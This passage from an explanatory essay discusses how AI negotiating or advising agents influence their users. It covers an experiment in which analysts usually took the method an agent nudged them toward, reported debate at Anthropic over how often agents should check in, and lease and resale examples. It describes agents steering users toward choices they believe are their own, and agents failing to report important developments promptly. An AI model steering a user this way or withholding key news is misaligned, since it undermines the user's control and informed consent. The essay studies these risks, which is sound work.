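Both methods were reasonable, so the experiment did not test whether analysts would catch an agent's errors. They lost nothing by accepting the agent's method, and busy people have good reason not to contest a choice that hardly matters. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation than on the choice of method. When it favoured applying the results to every farm, 54% of analysts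 recommended expanding the scheme, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With only 50 analysts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Analysts with the agent also made fewer serious mistakes. Three of the 50 made one, compared with six of the 11 who worked without an agent. However, those 11 had chosen not to use one and were less experienced on average.

In a negotiation, the choice between two reasonable options often determines how the surplus is divided. The director would accept either the plain five-year lease or the seven-year package, but the seven-year package is worth more to her. A system biased toward quick, simple deals could make an honest case for the five-year lease, and she might sign it believing the idea was hers.

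### How often an agent should check back

The developers of these agents have yet to settle when an agent should return to its user. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) cited two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, who said the company was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. A single unnamed person said that Anthropic was weighing how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the agents it bargains with. Realtid adds that the company doesn't want its agents to become "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment. The account describes a discussion, and the company may still decide on something quite different.

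An AI delegate could work like a lawyer, who usually chooses her own arguments and asks the client before accepting a settlement. The delegate would check in once, at the end, to protect the user from a deal she would hate. That check-in would have caught the second snowboard, but it would not have raised the asking price of the ruby, because the buyer had already seen the $40 listing.

More frequent check-ins would catch such things sooner, but they add waiting time and demand more attention. The agent can't predict which message will matter, so a fixed interval works badly. If the lease system reports after every tenth message, the director may approve nine small changes to the rent on Monday and hear about the landlord's refinancing on Thursday, after the system has told him that five years is her limit. A rule based on content, such as the surprise score of Kwon and colleagues, could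 have alerted her as soon as the landlord mentioned the refinancing.
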